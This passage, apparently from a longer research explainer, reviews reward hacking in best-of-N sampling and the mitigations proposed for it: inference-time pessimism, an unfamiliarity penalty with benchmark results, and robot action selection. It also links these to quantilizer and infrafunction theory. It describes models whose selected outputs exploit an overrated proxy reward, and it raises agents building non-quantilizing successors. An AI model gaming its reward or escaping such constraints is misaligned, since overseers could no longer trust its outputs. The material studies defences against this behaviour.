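The first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because it is also more likely to include a bad response that the reward model overrates. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the unavoidable shortfall is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001. Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the target policy never makes any response much more likely than the model does, the restriction that defines a quantilizer.

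Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, first uses a sample of responses to calculate a threshold λ. It then draws new responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score r exceeds the threshold. The first accepted response is the answer. This approximates a policy that gives each response a probability of

ν(y) · max(r(y) − λ, 0)/β,

where β sets the amount of caution. It is the same form as Appel's optimal policy for p = 2. With the ten levers and e = 0.8, a β of about 0.36 gives the probabilities of 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06 from before.

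Huang and colleagues prove that this method reaches the lowest possible shortfall, up to a constant factor, if β is about ε/√C. A designer may not know ε or C, but for any fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra samples can't push the true reward below the guaranteed level.

They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematical word problems, with several language models. Best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while their method's didn't fall. However, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports that the method struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most combinations of language model and reward model. The method's main advantage is therefore that a developer doesn't have to know when to stop sampling.

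The form of the penalty is still disputed. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) cites an argument that a KL penalty can be too weak to prevent reward hacking, and describes Huang and colleagues' method as more pessimistic. It proposes an approach between optimistic and pessimistic selection.

### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues think that staying close to the reference distribution is too conservative, because it penalises all unusual responses alike, including good ones. They instead lower each response's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then lower each new response's score in proportion to the network's squared prediction error. A large error means the response is probably unlike the typical ones.

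The experiments used a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to N = 512 responses per question. The small network learned only from responses to GSM8K questions, so the other two tests, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning problems), measure how well the penalty works on unfamiliar questions. Each entry gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

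| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty helps in all three tests, though it doesn't remove reward hacking. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy still falls 7.5 points from its peak when the reward model and the penalty are used together.

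Surprisingly, the penalty alone works best on the two harder tests. It selects the most typical response and ignores the reward model. This partly fits the theory, under which a bad enough proxy should be ignored. But the best policy under the theory would then be imitation, which corresponds to N = 1, and on BigBench-Hard a single random response is right at most about 17% of the time. The most typical of 512 responses is right 22% of the time, so being typical must itself be a sign of quality, which is not part of a worst-case analysis.

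In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty demoted it because it didn't follow the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing correctly formatted answers rather than from detecting bad reasoning.

The penalty also has to measure the right kind of unfamiliarity. When Yu and colleagues took features from a random network instead of from the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for their method in the same trial. A larger predictor that matched the reward model's features more closely gave worse results, because it also predicted unusual responses well.

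*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds a similar problem in models that control robots. With more candidate actions, selection increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high. One remedy in the paper is to choose at random among 75 candidates, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings of the random rule raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but a very random, and therefore more cautious, setting lost most of the gain.

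### What an experiment on infrafunctions would need

None of these experiments uses infrafunctions explicitly. Huang and colleagues come closest, since their error assumption and policy both match Appel's p = 2 case. The program by Aryal and colleagues takes the worst case over environments and treats the utility function as given.

The penalty that Yu and colleagues use amounts to a very simple infrafunction, in which the true value of each response could be as low as its penalised score, independently of the others. Every policy then has the same worst case, in which each response is worth exactly its penalised score. The agent therefore maximises the expected penalised score, as an ordinary maximiser would, and has no reason to randomise.

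The same happens if a developer trains several reward models and gives each response the lowest of their scores. Suppose one model scores responses A, B and C at 10, 0 and 4, and another scores them at 0, 10 and 4. The lowest scores are 0, 0 and 4, so the developer would choose C. An infrafunction takes the minimum only after averaging over the agent's choices. An even chance of A or B then scores 5 under both models, more than C's 4. A direct test of Appel's theory would have to score whole distributions of responses in this way. A test of its claims about stability would also have to let the agent make several decisions in a row, with a chance to build a successor that doesn't quantilize.
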